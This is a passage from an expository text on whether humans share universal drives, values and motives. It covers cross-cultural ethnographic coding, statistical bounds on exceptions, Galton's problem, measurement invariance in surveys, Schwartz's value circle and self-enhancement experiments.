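Curry and colleagues argue that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation, and they derive seven kinds of good behaviour from game theory: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. They predicted that people everywhere would consider all seven good. These are rules rather than drives, so a society may praise bravery even if its young men would rather avoid danger.

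In the 60 societies, the coders found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The other came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other passages about Chuuk praised respect for property, so Curry and colleagues counted no society as an exception.

A score of 961 out of 962 is less impressive given that the instructions told coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a favourable judgement. Calling a behaviour "loyalty" rather than "favouritism" already implies approval, and the choice of word may be the ethnographer's own. There was also no code for societies that were indifferent to the behaviour. When a reviewer asked about this, the authors answered that they would have noticed explicit indifference and had seen none.

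Some of the seven headings are also very broad. "Reciprocity" covers both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise. Suppose a neighbour cripples a man's ox and apologises. The man could demand compensation, take revenge or forgive him, and an ethnographer could record any of these as proof that the man's people value reciprocity, so the heading gives him no guidance. Societies differ on narrower questions. Curry and colleagues cite earlier work on the 186-society sample in which taking revenge was a prescribed duty in 48 of the 80 societies with data.

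The seven values also conflict. The coders noted 18 further passages in which people felt torn between two of them, half of which involved family and group. The researchers had the impression that some societies put family first and others the group, and that some demanded revenge where others wanted to keep the peace. They could not measure this because they had coded only whether a value was present. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong suggested that "cooperation" may be too indeterminate to establish which form of it suits which conditions. His example was a son whose father has stolen a sheep. Confucius held that the son should not report him, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

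Another commentator, the psychologist Paul Bloom, asked what would falsify the theory. He had utilitarian friends who gave kinship no special moral weight, and he knew that some anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such cases and found none, so these views must be outliers. They also hold that people will condemn a cooperative act that interferes with some greater cooperation. They explain the Chuuk thief similarly, saying that respect for dominance outranked respect for property. This may be correct, but the same kind of explanation could fit almost any counterexample unless someone specifies beforehand which value should take priority in which circumstances.

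Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, later extended the search to 256 societies, using a computer to count morally relevant words from a purpose-built dictionary instead of coding by hand. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living, and the results agreed with the earlier coding. Automated counting avoids errors caused by coders' fatigue or hopes for a particular result, but both studies used the same archive, so both miss whatever the ethnographers didn't write down.

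### Suicide and the drive to survive

If a survival drive means prolonging one's own life by every means, a single suicide refutes the claim that everyone has it. The archive can show whether suicide occurs only in a few unusual societies, and the circumstances in which people turn to it. Syme and colleagues searched the 60-society sample for any mention of suicide and found it in 53 societies. Of the 474 records they gathered, 224 described particular cases and 250 described how a people explained or judged suicide in general.

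Seven societies had no record of suicide: the Somali, Khasi, Andamanese, Sinhalese, Aranda, Bororo and Yanoama. This is probably because ethnographers wrote less about these peoples, or less of the relevant kind, so the missing records are weak evidence that suicide never occurred there. Curry and colleagues had found an average of only 2.4 of their seven morals in these societies, compared with 4.7 in the other 53, and just one each for the Somali and the Khasi. They also report that the more paragraphs the archive held on a society, the more morals they found there, with a correlation of 0.43.

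Syme and colleagues wanted to test two evolutionary explanations, both of which work as conditional rules. In the *inclusive fitness model*, someone who is unlikely to have children or help relatives, and whose care is a heavy burden on those relatives, may do more for the genes they share by dying. In the *bargaining model*, a person with good prospects is in serious trouble, cannot escape it alone, and is in conflict with the people who could help. By risking death, the person gives them credible evidence of need. On this account, the suicide attempt evolved as a dangerous strategy, and death is an accidental result. Neither model requires conscious calculation.

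The records contain examples of both. Among the Copper Inuit of the Arctic, old people who could no longer keep up with the dogs sometimes asked a close relative to end their lives. A Kapauku girl in New Guinea tried several times to kill herself because her family was forcing her to marry a man she disliked. They beat her after every attempt but eventually let her marry the man she loved.

The records fit the bargaining model better. In 47 of the 53 societies, at least one record described a serious threat to the person's prospects. Powerlessness appeared in records from 45 societies and conflict with others in records from 41. Records from 16 societies described someone who was a burden, and records from only 3 described a suicide that left others better off. Syme and colleagues conclude that suicidal behaviour of the bargaining kind is probably a human universal.

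This claim goes further than the evidence. A single record was enough to count for a whole society, and the coders knew both hypotheses. More seriously, the study had no comparison group. Quarrels, thwarted marriages and loss of status happen to many people who never attempt suicide, and without knowing how often, we cannot tell how much these troubles raise the risk. The records are also a skewed sample of suicidal behaviour. About 85 per cent concern deaths, whereas among young adults in the United States attempts are ten to a hundred or more times as common as deaths. Ethnographers and their informants were probably more likely to remember deaths than attempts.

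The claim that everyone has a drive to survive, in the strict sense, is therefore false in at least 53 of the 60 societies. The weaker claim that people avoid death unless another motive outweighs it fits every record, but almost any record would fit it, since an observer can always name a motive that outweighed survival. The bargaining model at least specifies the circumstances in which people risk death. It also explains how someone with a strong drive to survive can attempt suicide, because the risk proves something to the girl's family only if she and they value her life highly.

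### What the Northern Aché lost

In all of these studies, researchers had to guess whether a missing trait was absent from the society or just left out of the written record. Hill could judge this better for the Northern Aché because he lived with them for more than 120 months between 1977 and 2020, according to ASU News, while inclusion in the 60-society sample requires little more than 12. He learned the language, ate with families and listened to their children cry, but he never saw anyone dance or heard anyone sing to a baby.

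He also saw parents calm fussy babies with playful talk, funny faces and tickling instead. Adults did sing, but men sang alone, mostly about hunting, and women sang about relatives who had died. He was close enough to hear a lullaby, yet nobody sang one. When an ethnographer simply fails to mention lullabies, we have none of this evidence that they were absent.

The Northern Aché probably lost dancing and lullabies in a population collapse, which seems also to have ended their shamanism, gardening and ability to make fire. Alternatively, the two customs may have died out later, after the Northern Aché were settled on reservations, where puberty ceremonies and hunting magic also disappeared. A photograph shows their neighbours, the Southern Aché, playing flutes and dancing together, which makes it more plausible that the northerners once danced too. UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies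 Aren’t Universal Human Behaviors* adds that missionaries may have introduced lullabies and dancing since Hill's fieldwork ended.

Singh's earlier research supported the claim that people in every society sing to infants, but he now says that cultural transmission matters much more than he had suspected. He suggests that people may still have evolved to respond to lullabies. This suggestion concerns a psychological mechanism in all people rather than a behaviour in all societies, so one society without the behaviour cannot refute it.

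To test whether everyone is born with a response to lullabies, researchers could play unfamiliar lullabies and equally unfamiliar songs of other kinds to Northern Aché babies who had never heard a lullaby, and measure how quickly they calmed down. If babies elsewhere relaxed more to the lullabies and these babies reliably did not, that would be evidence against the claim. If all the babies relaxed just as much to any soft voice, the response would be real but not specific to lullabies. Missionaries may already have made the experiment impossible among the Aché, but researchers could still compare lullabies with other soft singing in other groups of babies.

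No result could refute a vaguer version of the claim. If "people have a capacity for lullabies" means only that they could learn to sing and enjoy them, it is true, but the same is true of skills such as driving a car. A stronger version, that parents feel an urge strong enough to make them invent lullabies for themselves, has already failed, because the Northern Aché did not reinvent them. They tickled their babies instead, so whatever mechanism they have does not compel parents to sing.

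### When no exceptions turn up

One well-documented exception refutes "every society has it", while no number of confirmations can prove it. Confirmations do limit how common exceptions can be. Suppose a share *p* of all societies lacks the trait, and researchers examine *n* of them, chosen at random and independent of one another. The chance that none of the *n* lacks the trait is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, such a clean result would be very unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which its chance falls to 5 per cent:

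(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 societies without an exception the bound is 4.9 per cent, and for 186 it is 1.6 per cent. If ethnographers could have described 5,000 societies, a bound of 1.6 per cent would allow up to 80 exceptions. With a single exception in the sample, the 3 becomes about 4.7. Romantic love has one exception in 148 societies, leaving out the ethnographies with no information on it, so it could be missing from up to 3.2 per cent of societies.

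Societies without relevant evidence do not count toward *n*. Curry and colleagues had a sample of 60, but for each behaviour only some of the ethnographers had recorded a moral judgement. Applying the formula to those societies gives quite different bounds:

| Behaviour that people considered good | Societies with evidence | Upper bound on societies that consider it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 5.4% |
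| Helping kin | 47 | 6.2% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 6.6% |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 6.7% |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 8.2% |
| Being brave | 32 | 8.9% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 28.3% |

"No counterexamples" is true of every row, but for the last row it is compatible with more than a quarter of societies disapproving.

The bound also assumes that any exception would appear in the text. If ethnographers had recorded only half of the exceptions they encountered, the bound would double, to 9.7 per cent for 60 societies with no recorded exception. They may well have missed some, because a visitor who is told that a people looks after its old would have to stay a long time to find out if this were false.

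### Shared ancestors and neighbours

The formula also treats each society as a separate piece of evidence, although many societies inherited a custom from the same ancestors or adopted it from neighbours. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. In an extreme case, 60 societies might form 20 sets of three, with each set taking its custom from a single source. That would leave only 20 independent observations and raise the upper bound from 4.9 to 13.9 per cent.

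The 60-society sample reduces the problem by taking one society from each culture area, but Curry and colleagues acknowledge that this does not solve it. Adding societies can make it worse. The 256 societies in Alfano and colleagues' sample necessarily include many more close neighbours and relatives than a sample with one society per area, so the effective *n* is well short of 256.

Linguists have done the most to correct for this. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) tested 191 if-then claims about grammar on Grambank, a database of 2,430 languages. One is that if a language normally puts the verb after the subject and object, it will put words like "in" and "for" after the noun.

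They began with a simple regression to test whether languages with one feature tend to have the other. It supported 174 of the 191 claims. They then added a family tree of the world's languages and a map of where people speak them, to account for resemblances between related or neighbouring languages. Because nobody knows the true tree, they repeated the analysis on 100 versions of it. Only 89 claims were still supported. For these, they compared two models of how languages changed along the branches of the tree. In the first, the two features changed independently, while in the second, the state of one feature affected how readily the other changed. The evidence clearly favoured the second model for 60 claims.

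| Test | Claims supported |
|---|---|
| Simple regression | 174 of 191 (91%) |
| After allowing for ancestry and location | 89 of 191 (47%) |
| Also supported by the history of changes | 60 of 191 (31%) |

About half of the patterns that looked universal in the raw counts thus appeared only because languages resemble their relatives and neighbours. The remaining 60 are better evidence than any count of languages could be, because well-supported combinations developed repeatedly in separate families. The verb-last pattern is among the best supported. Verkerk and colleagues suspect that common pressures on how people think and communicate produced these patterns, though they say their method cannot identify which pressures. The result also depends somewhat on the tree. When they controlled for language families as simple categories instead, 67 of the 89 patterns held up.

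Sweeping claims, such as one about all the prefixes and suffixes of a language at once, did badly. A claim about every affix can fail in more ways than the same claim about one affix, because it has to hold for all of them. This is consistent with the rule that a broader description fits more cases, since that rule concerns descriptions that specify less, and a sweeping claim specifies more. Many very specific claims also failed.

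Researchers could test some claims about drives in the same way. Syme and colleagues found that records fitting the inclusive fitness model were more common at higher latitudes, perhaps because an infirm relative is a heavier burden in a harsh climate. They describe this result as exploratory and treated the cultures as independent. But Arctic peoples share ancestors and neighbours as well as a harsh climate, so a custom that arose once and spread could produce the same pattern. A family tree of the societies would help separate the two explanations.

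The method cannot do this for a trait that every society has, because it relies on the places on the tree where a trait appeared or disappeared, and a trait without exceptions has none. A family tree therefore can't show whether cooking goes back to the earliest humans, as Brown thinks, or whether each people took it up independently. For the same reason, researchers can't use the trait to work out how far the effective *n* falls below 60 or 186. They have to estimate the shortfall from traits that do vary, and assume that these spread in a similar way.

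### How many people in each society

A count of societies weights a village and an empire equally, and it does not show how many people in each have a given drive. Jankowiak and Fischer required only one documented incident of passionate love per society, and they stress that not everyone falls in love, even in cultures that celebrate it in films and novels. They quote John Turi, a Sami herder, who wrote that some people are so amorous by nature that for a time they can think of nothing else, and that not everyone is still in love afterwards. Jankowiak and Fischer suspected that a larger share of Americans than of Yanomamo or Tiv experience romantic love, but nobody had measured it.

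A trait found in most societies can still be rare among people. Suppose all societies have equal populations. If a trait appears in 90 per cent of them, but only one person in ten has it in each, then 9 per cent of humanity has it. If another trait appears in half of the societies, and 80 per cent of the people there have it, then 40 per cent of humanity has it. The second trait is more than four times as common among people, although the first comes close to being a near universal.

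People who share a value may want different things from it. In their comment on Curry and colleagues, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other, and both then judged ways of splitting the pay. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. An ethnographer could still correctly report that both players valued fairness.

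## Surveys of motives and needs across countries

An ethnographer can report that a people values family without knowing how strongly each person values it or what they would give up for it. Questionnaires can help answer both questions. Researchers ask thousands of people how much they agree with statements such as "Caring for family members is important to me", then compare the answers with those to statements about status, danger or romance. They have to assume that each statement means the same thing to a student in Dakar as to one in Vienna.

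The results can support three different claims. One is that people everywhere share a list of motives, each of which matters at least somewhat in every country. Another is that they share a structure, in which the same motives go together and the same ones conflict. The third is that they share a ranking, with the motives in the same order of importance. The woman whose father fell ill eight hours from her job already knows that people care about both family and work, and that the two can conflict. If she has two options, one better for her family and the other better for her work, a list of both motives gives her 0 bits of guidance about which to choose, while a ranking gives her 1 bit.

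### Measurement invariance, step by step

Psychologists model a motive as a hidden quantity that affects the answers to several questionnaire items. For one item in one country, the model is:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the motive + error

The intercept is the answer to expect from someone whose motive has a strength of zero. The loading is how much the answer rises when the motive becomes one unit stronger, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if the link between motive and answers is the same in every country. To test this, researchers fit the model to all the countries at once, require more and more of it to be equal, and check at each step whether it still fits the data. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, a study of 456 people from Poland and 441 from the United States, goes through the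 three usual steps:

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which motive | Whether motives divide up in the same way |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Correlations, for example between a motive and happiness |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The average strength of a motive |

Suppose the item is "I would lend my brother money", on a scale from 1 to 7. In two countries the loading is 1 and the motive has an average strength of 2. In the first country the intercept is 3, so the average answer is 5. In the second it is bad manners to admit that you might refuse, so everyone marks one point higher, which raises the intercept to 4 and the average to 6. Researchers could still compare how closely care for brothers is associated with happiness in the two countries, because the loadings are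 equal. But they would be wrong to conclude from the averages that people in the second country care more about their brothers, because the difference comes from manners.

Exact equality is rare. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, report that researchers often ignore the problem and compare averages anyway. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues also criticise this habit in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*. Van De Schoot and colleagues describe a study of soldiers who went to war in Afghanistan or Iraq. Questions about post-traumatic stress worked so differently before and after the soldiers' traumatic experiences that comparing the two sets of scores was virtually impossible. Translating a question into another language can also change what it measures. Newer methods allow loadings and intercepts to differ between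 countries as long as the differences stay close to zero.

Some researchers think this approach is too strict. Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance: An Overstated Problem with Misconceived Causes*, argue that invariance can fail for purely arithmetical reasons. If almost everyone in a country marks 7 on every item about family, the answers vary little, so the items will correlate less than elsewhere even if they mean the same thing. *The mismeasure of culture* (2025) traces the tests to worries about fairness when institutions select individuals for high-stakes places. The speaker in a talk of the same title argued that a measure of culture need not be invariant as long as it relates to other facts about groups in the right way.

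*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), a reply to Welzel, disputes the assumption that a value is made up of its survey items, as a price index is made up of prices, rather than being a hidden cause of people's answers. The reply seems right about drives. Researchers infer a drive from what people report, so the reports have to be effects of the drive. An item that picks up affection in one country and manners in another is a poor measure of the drive.

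### Lists of needs

Tay and Diener (2011), in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, used the Gallup World Poll to study 60,865 people in 123 countries. The poll had questions about whether people had enough food and shelter, felt safe, had others to rely on, felt respected, could learn and do what they were good at, and could choose how to spend their time. Across world regions, people who met more of these needs reported greater well-being. Food and shelter were most closely linked to how people rated their lives as a whole, while social support and respect were most closely linked to pleasant feelings.

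This is good evidence for a shared list of needs, but not for a ranking, since their order depends on the kind of well-being measured. Tay and Diener also found that each need was linked to well-being largely regardless of whether people had met the others. That counts against a strict reading of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, in which respect matters little to someone who is still hungry. A need also differs from a drive, since a man may be happier because his neighbours respect him without ever having tried to earn their respect.

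*Basic psychological needs satisfaction* (2025) tested the structure directly in 76,597 people from 32 countries, who answered in 22 languages. The questionnaire has separate items for the satisfaction and frustration of three needs, autonomy, competence and relatedness (feeling close to others), which makes six factors. The same six factors appeared across countries and languages, with partial to strong invariance. Partial invariance means that some items had to be given their own loadings or intercepts in some countries. The data came from the International Sex Survey, so the participants were people willing to answer questions about sex.

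*Social motives of university students in seven countries*, a smaller study of 1,516 students, compared the strength of five motives: to belong, to understand, to control, to think well of oneself and to trust. The scale had full scalar invariance between Australia and the United States, and between Australia and Austria. Across all seven countries, which included China (Macao), Malaysia and the Philippines, the researchers established only partial scalar invariance, and only after they dropped the motive to understand, which is arguably the closest of the five to a search for meaning. They found that the profile of motives was very similar across countries, although three Asian groups had a stronger motive to belong. This is some evidence that students in these countries share a ranking of the four remaining motives.

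All these studies began with a list of motives that the researchers had written. Such a survey can show that a listed motive matters in Malaysia, but it cannot reveal a motive that Malaysians have and the list omits.

### Family care and mate seeking

The clearest evidence for a ranking of motives comes from the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, a questionnaire of 66 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. It covers self-protection, avoiding disease, belonging to groups, status, finding a mate, keeping a partner, and caring for family and children. *Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2020) analyses answers from 7,296 people in 27 countries. In every country, the average rating was higher for family care than for seeking a mate.

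The difference was large, at 1.54 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, one person's score for mate seeking will exceed another person's score for family care only about one time in seven. Ko and colleagues looked for groups in which the order might reverse. Men, students and single people gave more weight to finding a mate than others did, but each group still rated family care higher. Among single people the difference was 1.03 standard deviations.

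Ko, Pick and colleagues (2021) later corrected the article in a *Corrigendum*, so the safest figures are the averages in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022). This dataset includes 15,915 people in 42 countries, some surveyed before the COVID-19 pandemic and others in 2020. Family care scored above mate seeking in every country, by between 1.2 points in Japan and 3.7 in Nigeria. It also scored above status, self-protection and avoiding disease in every country, even during the pandemic. Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) report in *Family still matters* that the motive to avoid disease rose by about half a standard deviation in 2020, while family care hardly changed.

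Below and beside family care, the order varies. These are averages from the first wave in six of the countries:

| Country | Care for family | Keeping a partner | Status | Self-protection | Mate seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5.36 | 6.03 | 4.38 | 3.64 | 3.13 |
| Japan | 5.34 | 5.10 | 4.06 | 4.55 | 4.18 |
| Mexico | 5.18 | 5.57 | 4.56 | 5.06 | 3.41 |
| Senegal | 6.39 | 5.41 | 5.81 | 5.48 | 3.37 |
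| Ukraine | 5.69 | 5.42 | 4.99 | 3.81 | 3.26 |
| United States | 5.21 | 5.69 | 4.37 | 4.46 | 3.27 |

Self-protection scored above status in 17 of the 32 first-wave countries and below it in 15. Keeping a partner scored above care for family in 18 countries and below it in 14. Some of these differences are tiny and could be chance, and only people with a partner answered the items about keeping one. Still, the results do not show a universal ranking between keeping a partner and caring for family. In Sweden, which joined in the second wave, belonging to groups also scored above care for family.

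Measurement invariance does not make scores on different motives comparable. One family item says that caring for relatives "is important to me", while one mate-seeking item says "I spend a lot of time thinking about ways to meet possible dating partners". The first is easy to agree with, but the second describes something close to a preoccupation. If the wording added one point to family care in every country, the items could still be perfectly invariant, and the ranking would come out the same in all 42 countries because they all used the same questionnaire. The self-protection items have a similar flaw. Someone who seldom thinks about dangerous people may just live in a safe town, so her answers do not show how much she would risk for her brother.

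A forced ranking avoids some of this. Ko and colleagues had 3,214 adults rank ten goals. Keeping a partner and caring for family most often came first, and mate seeking overwhelmingly came last. But this was an unusual group, with an average age of 47 and drawn from a population interested in life coaching. People in the 42-country samples rated the motives instead of ranking them, which is a weaker method.

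People may also exaggerate their devotion to their families. Ko and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but note that participants were anonymous and that the pattern varied little between societies with very different attitudes to casual sex. They recommend that future researchers measure behaviour as well.

The order also depends on which goal people have in mind. In another study that Ko and colleagues describe, 565 people imagined what they would be doing if they were pursuing meaning, fulfilling their potential or maximising pleasure, and then rated how far each answer reflected the various motives. For fulfilling their potential, status ranked highest. For pleasure, finding a mate scored about as high as family. For meaning, family again scored well above finding a mate, but friendship and belonging scored higher than keeping a partner. A person can give all three orders without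 contradicting herself, so it isn't obvious which should count as the ranking of her motives.

Even a reliable ranking of motives doesn't show how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. Most people who put family first still go to work when a relative has a cold. To advise the woman with the sick father, we would need to know how much of her career is worth giving up for a given amount of care for him. The ranking would settle her choice if she stood to gain or lose about as much on each side, but that is seldom the case.

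### Schwartz's circle of values

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz built the most widely used theory of values, which he defines as broad goals that guide people's lives across many situations. According to *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, he holds that values answer three requirements of human existence: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. He derives ten basic values from these requirements: conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for those close to you).

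The theory's main claim is that the values form a circle, in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Benevolence lies next to universalism and across from power and achievement, so helping a colleague tends to express both benevolence and universalism, and may make it harder to win a promotion over her. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* describes how the circle reduces to two broad oppositions: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

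Because the circle is continuous, researchers can divide it into as many values as they like. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, explain that the usual versions have 10 or 19. The claim that "humans share ten basic values" therefore partly reflects a choice about where to divide the circle, whereas the arrangement of the values around it is the part of the theory that could turn out false.

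The circular model of values has held up fairly well. *Values, intercultural sensitivity, and uncertainty management* reports that researchers have found the circle in many different societies, although their priorities differ. According to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, researchers have validated the model in more than 80 countries, but results in Chinese samples have been inconsistent. Because so many people live in China, this is a considerable exception to a claim about humanity.

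Comparing the average strength of values across countries is harder than finding their circular arrangement. With data from eight countries, exact tests had established scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values. Cieciuch and colleagues applied an approximate test to the same data and established it for all 19. Whether two countries can be compared on how much they value tradition may therefore depend on the test used. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of questionnaires, finds mostly moderate to high internal consistency for the shorter portrait-based versions, which means that items for the same value tend to go together. Such consistency is necessary for comparing countries but far from sufficient.

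In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi also looked for a shared ranking of values. They compared schoolteachers in 56 nations, students in 54, and representative or nearly representative samples in 13. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism were consistently the most important values, while power, tradition and stimulation were the least important. This is probably the strongest evidence that people in different countries rank broad goals similarly, at least on average.

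The ranking helps most with choices that few people find hard, such as whether to help a friend or dominate him. The woman with the sick father is choosing between benevolence, which favours going home, and self-direction, which favours the life she has chosen in the city. Both values rank near the top everywhere, so the ranking gives her little help. Even if she put benevolence first, people who share that value might disagree about what it requires of her.

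### Empathy and meaning in life

The largest comparison of empathy is *Differences in Empathic Concern and Perspective Taking Across 63 Countries* (Chopik, O'Brien and Konrath, 2017). It surveyed 104,365 adults online about how readily they feel concern for others and how often they try to see things from another person's point of view. Ecuador had the highest total score and Lithuania the lowest. Empathy tended to be higher in more collectivist countries, where people put more weight on the groups they belong to.

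These data fit the claim that empathy is a shared motive, since people in every country reported some. Placing Ecuador above Lithuania requires equal intercepts, meaning that people with the same level of empathy would get the same average score in both countries, but people in one country may be readier to describe themselves as kind. The study does not rank motives, because participants did not weigh empathy against anything else, and a person's level of empathy does not show how they would weigh it.

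Meaning in life is harder to study as a motive, because having it is different from looking for it. Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations*, used a Gallup question about whether people felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Across 132 nations, people in poorer countries were more likely to say yes, partly because they were more religious, even though they were less satisfied with their lives. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *The Global Flourishing Study*, which follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Many of the richer countries did well on financial security but less well on meaning and relationships.

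None of this shows that people are searching for meaning. Someone who has always known that her purpose is to serve God may never have looked for one. *The Meaningful Life in Japan and the United States* (Steger, Kawabata and colleagues, 2008) measured having meaning and searching for it separately in young adults. The Americans reported more meaning and the Japanese more searching. Americans who searched more tended to feel that they had less meaning and to be less happy, while Japanese who searched more tended to feel that they had more meaning and to be happier. So "the search for meaning" could go on a shared list, but it looks like a response to something missing in the United States and like part of living well in Japan.

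The Pew Research Center (2021), in *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, asked nearly 19,000 adults in 17 advanced economies to describe in their own words what gave their lives meaning. Family was the most common topic in 14 of the 17. The exceptions were Spain (health), South Korea (material well-being) and Taiwan (society). The result agrees with the high scores for family care in the motive surveys, and the wording of an item can't explain it this time, because people weren't choosing from the researchers' list. But the survey measured how often people mentioned a topic, not how much they would sacrifice for it, and all 17 places are rich.

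### Who answers the questions

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan called psychology's usual participants WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They cited a survey of articles in leading journals in which 96 per cent of participants came from countries with 12 per cent of the world's population. A narrow sample matters only if populations differ in the relevant respects, so they collected studies that compared populations. One concerned the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American students judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari were hardly affected. WEIRD participants were at one end of the range in this and several other comparisons, so they were a poor basis for generalizing about everyone else.

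Recruiting in more countries makes samples less Western, but the participants are often still educated and relatively rich, so only part of the WEIRD problem is solved. Participants in the first wave of the 42-country project had an average age of 24, and 62 per cent were women. On average, they placed themselves at 6.2 on a ladder from 1 to 10 for money, education and respected jobs. In *Family still matters*, Pick and colleagues acknowledge that many national samples consisted of undergraduates or came from a single community, and that they probably over-represent better-off people. A student in Kampala may have more in common with a student in Toronto than with a Ugandan farmer, in which case comparing students could make countries look more alike than they are.

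A bigger sample of the same people doesn't help. If a recruiting method reaches only some of a population, the resulting error is:

error = share not reached × (average of those reached − average of those not reached)

Suppose a university survey can reach 20 per cent of a country's adults, who average 5.8 on some motive, while the other 80 per cent average 5.0. The survey will overestimate the national average by 0.64 points, which is the share of adults it cannot reach (0.8) multiplied by the gap between the two groups (0.8 points). Increasing the sample from 200 participants to 200,000 would not reduce this error.

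Because the samples were young, some included very few parents. In the second wave, the average score for care of one's children was 1.00 in Singapore and 7.00 in Turkey, the lowest and highest possible scores, with no variation in either sample. Pick and colleagues flag both figures because ten parents or fewer had answered. However, the samples' youth probably biased the results against ranking family care above mate seeking. Ko and colleagues found that American undergraduates were more interested in finding a mate than the older samples were, and family care still ranked higher. Wider sampling is therefore unlikely to overturn that result, though it might well change the less stable order of status and self-protection.

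Countries also do not split neatly into WEIRD and non-WEIRD groups. When Pick and colleagues grouped the first-wave countries by their motives, South Korea resembled Canada, and the United States was closer to Peru than to most other English-speaking countries.

Large polls such as Gallup's aim for representative national samples, which solves much of this problem, but they have room for only a question or two on each topic. Researchers can't estimate a separate loading for a motive they measured with one yes-or-no question, so they can't test invariance in the way described above. They mostly have to choose between giving a long questionnaire to students and giving a short one to a representative sample.

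Most long questionnaires exclude people who can't read, which can make a pattern look more universal than it is. Psychologists had found the Big Five pattern of personality traits in student samples from about 50 cultures before researchers reported that it failed among the Tsimane of Bolivia. To survey the Tsimane, the researchers had to go to their villages and read the questions aloud.

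## Experiments on the need for positive self-regard

Psychologists can ask people in a questionnaire whether they like to think well of themselves, or they can run an experiment in which they tell people that they have just done badly and watch what they do next. Such experiments produced opposite results in North America and Japan, and the argument that followed depends heavily on what "thinking well of oneself" means.

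*Is There a Universal Need for Positive Self-Regard?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 1999) started the argument by questioning a basic assumption of social psychology, that people want to have, improve and keep a good opinion of themselves. Using Japan as a test case, it concluded that this need grew out of North American culture. Constantine Sedikides, Lowell Gaertner and others replied that the need is equally strong everywhere and that culture affects only how people satisfy it.

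### Four levels of universality

In a 2005 paper, Norenzayan and Heine proposed ranking claims about psychological universals in levels. A claim's level depends on whether the mental process exists in every culture, whether people everywhere use it for the same purpose, and whether they use it equally readily.

| Level | Exists everywhere? | Same purpose? | Used as readily? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility universal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
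| Functional universal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Existential universal | Yes | No | Not required |
| Nonuniversal | No | – | – |

Doing sums on an imagined abacus is a nonuniversal, because people who have never trained on an abacus can't do it. The disputed case is *self-enhancement*, which Heine defines as a tendency to dwell on good information about oneself and give it more weight than bad information. If everyone can self-enhance, but people in some places do it to feel confident and people elsewhere do it for another reason, it is an existential universal. If it serves the same purpose everywhere but Japanese people do it less often than Americans, it is a functional universal. It is an accessibility universal only if both groups do it equally often.

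Brown classifies traits by how many societies have them, whereas the ladder also ranks processes by what people use them for and how often. A process's rank still depends on how we describe it.

### Working on after success or failure

In *Divergent Consequences of Success and Failure in Japan and North America*, Heine, Kitayama and colleagues (2001) measured what students did after good or bad news about themselves. In *Self-Improving Motivations and Collectivism*, Heine and Raineri (2009) repeated one of these experiments in Chile and described the procedure in detail.

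Students first took a short word test, which the experimenter presented as a reliable measure of creativity. For each item, they had to find one word that goes with three others, such as "dream" for "sleep", "fantasy" and "day". Some students got mostly easy items and a sheet of invented results that made their score look high, while others got mostly hard items and a sheet that made their score look low. The students marked their own tests and put them in an envelope, and the experimenter did not know who had which version.

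The next step was a supposed test of emotional intelligence, but the computer appeared to crash. The experimenter pretended to panic, went to find the professor, and left the student with a sheet of paper. One side had more word problems and the other had a drawing puzzle, in which the student had to trace a figure without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. Students could pass the time as they liked. From an observation room, the experimenter timed how long they worked on each task, up to a total of 20 minutes.

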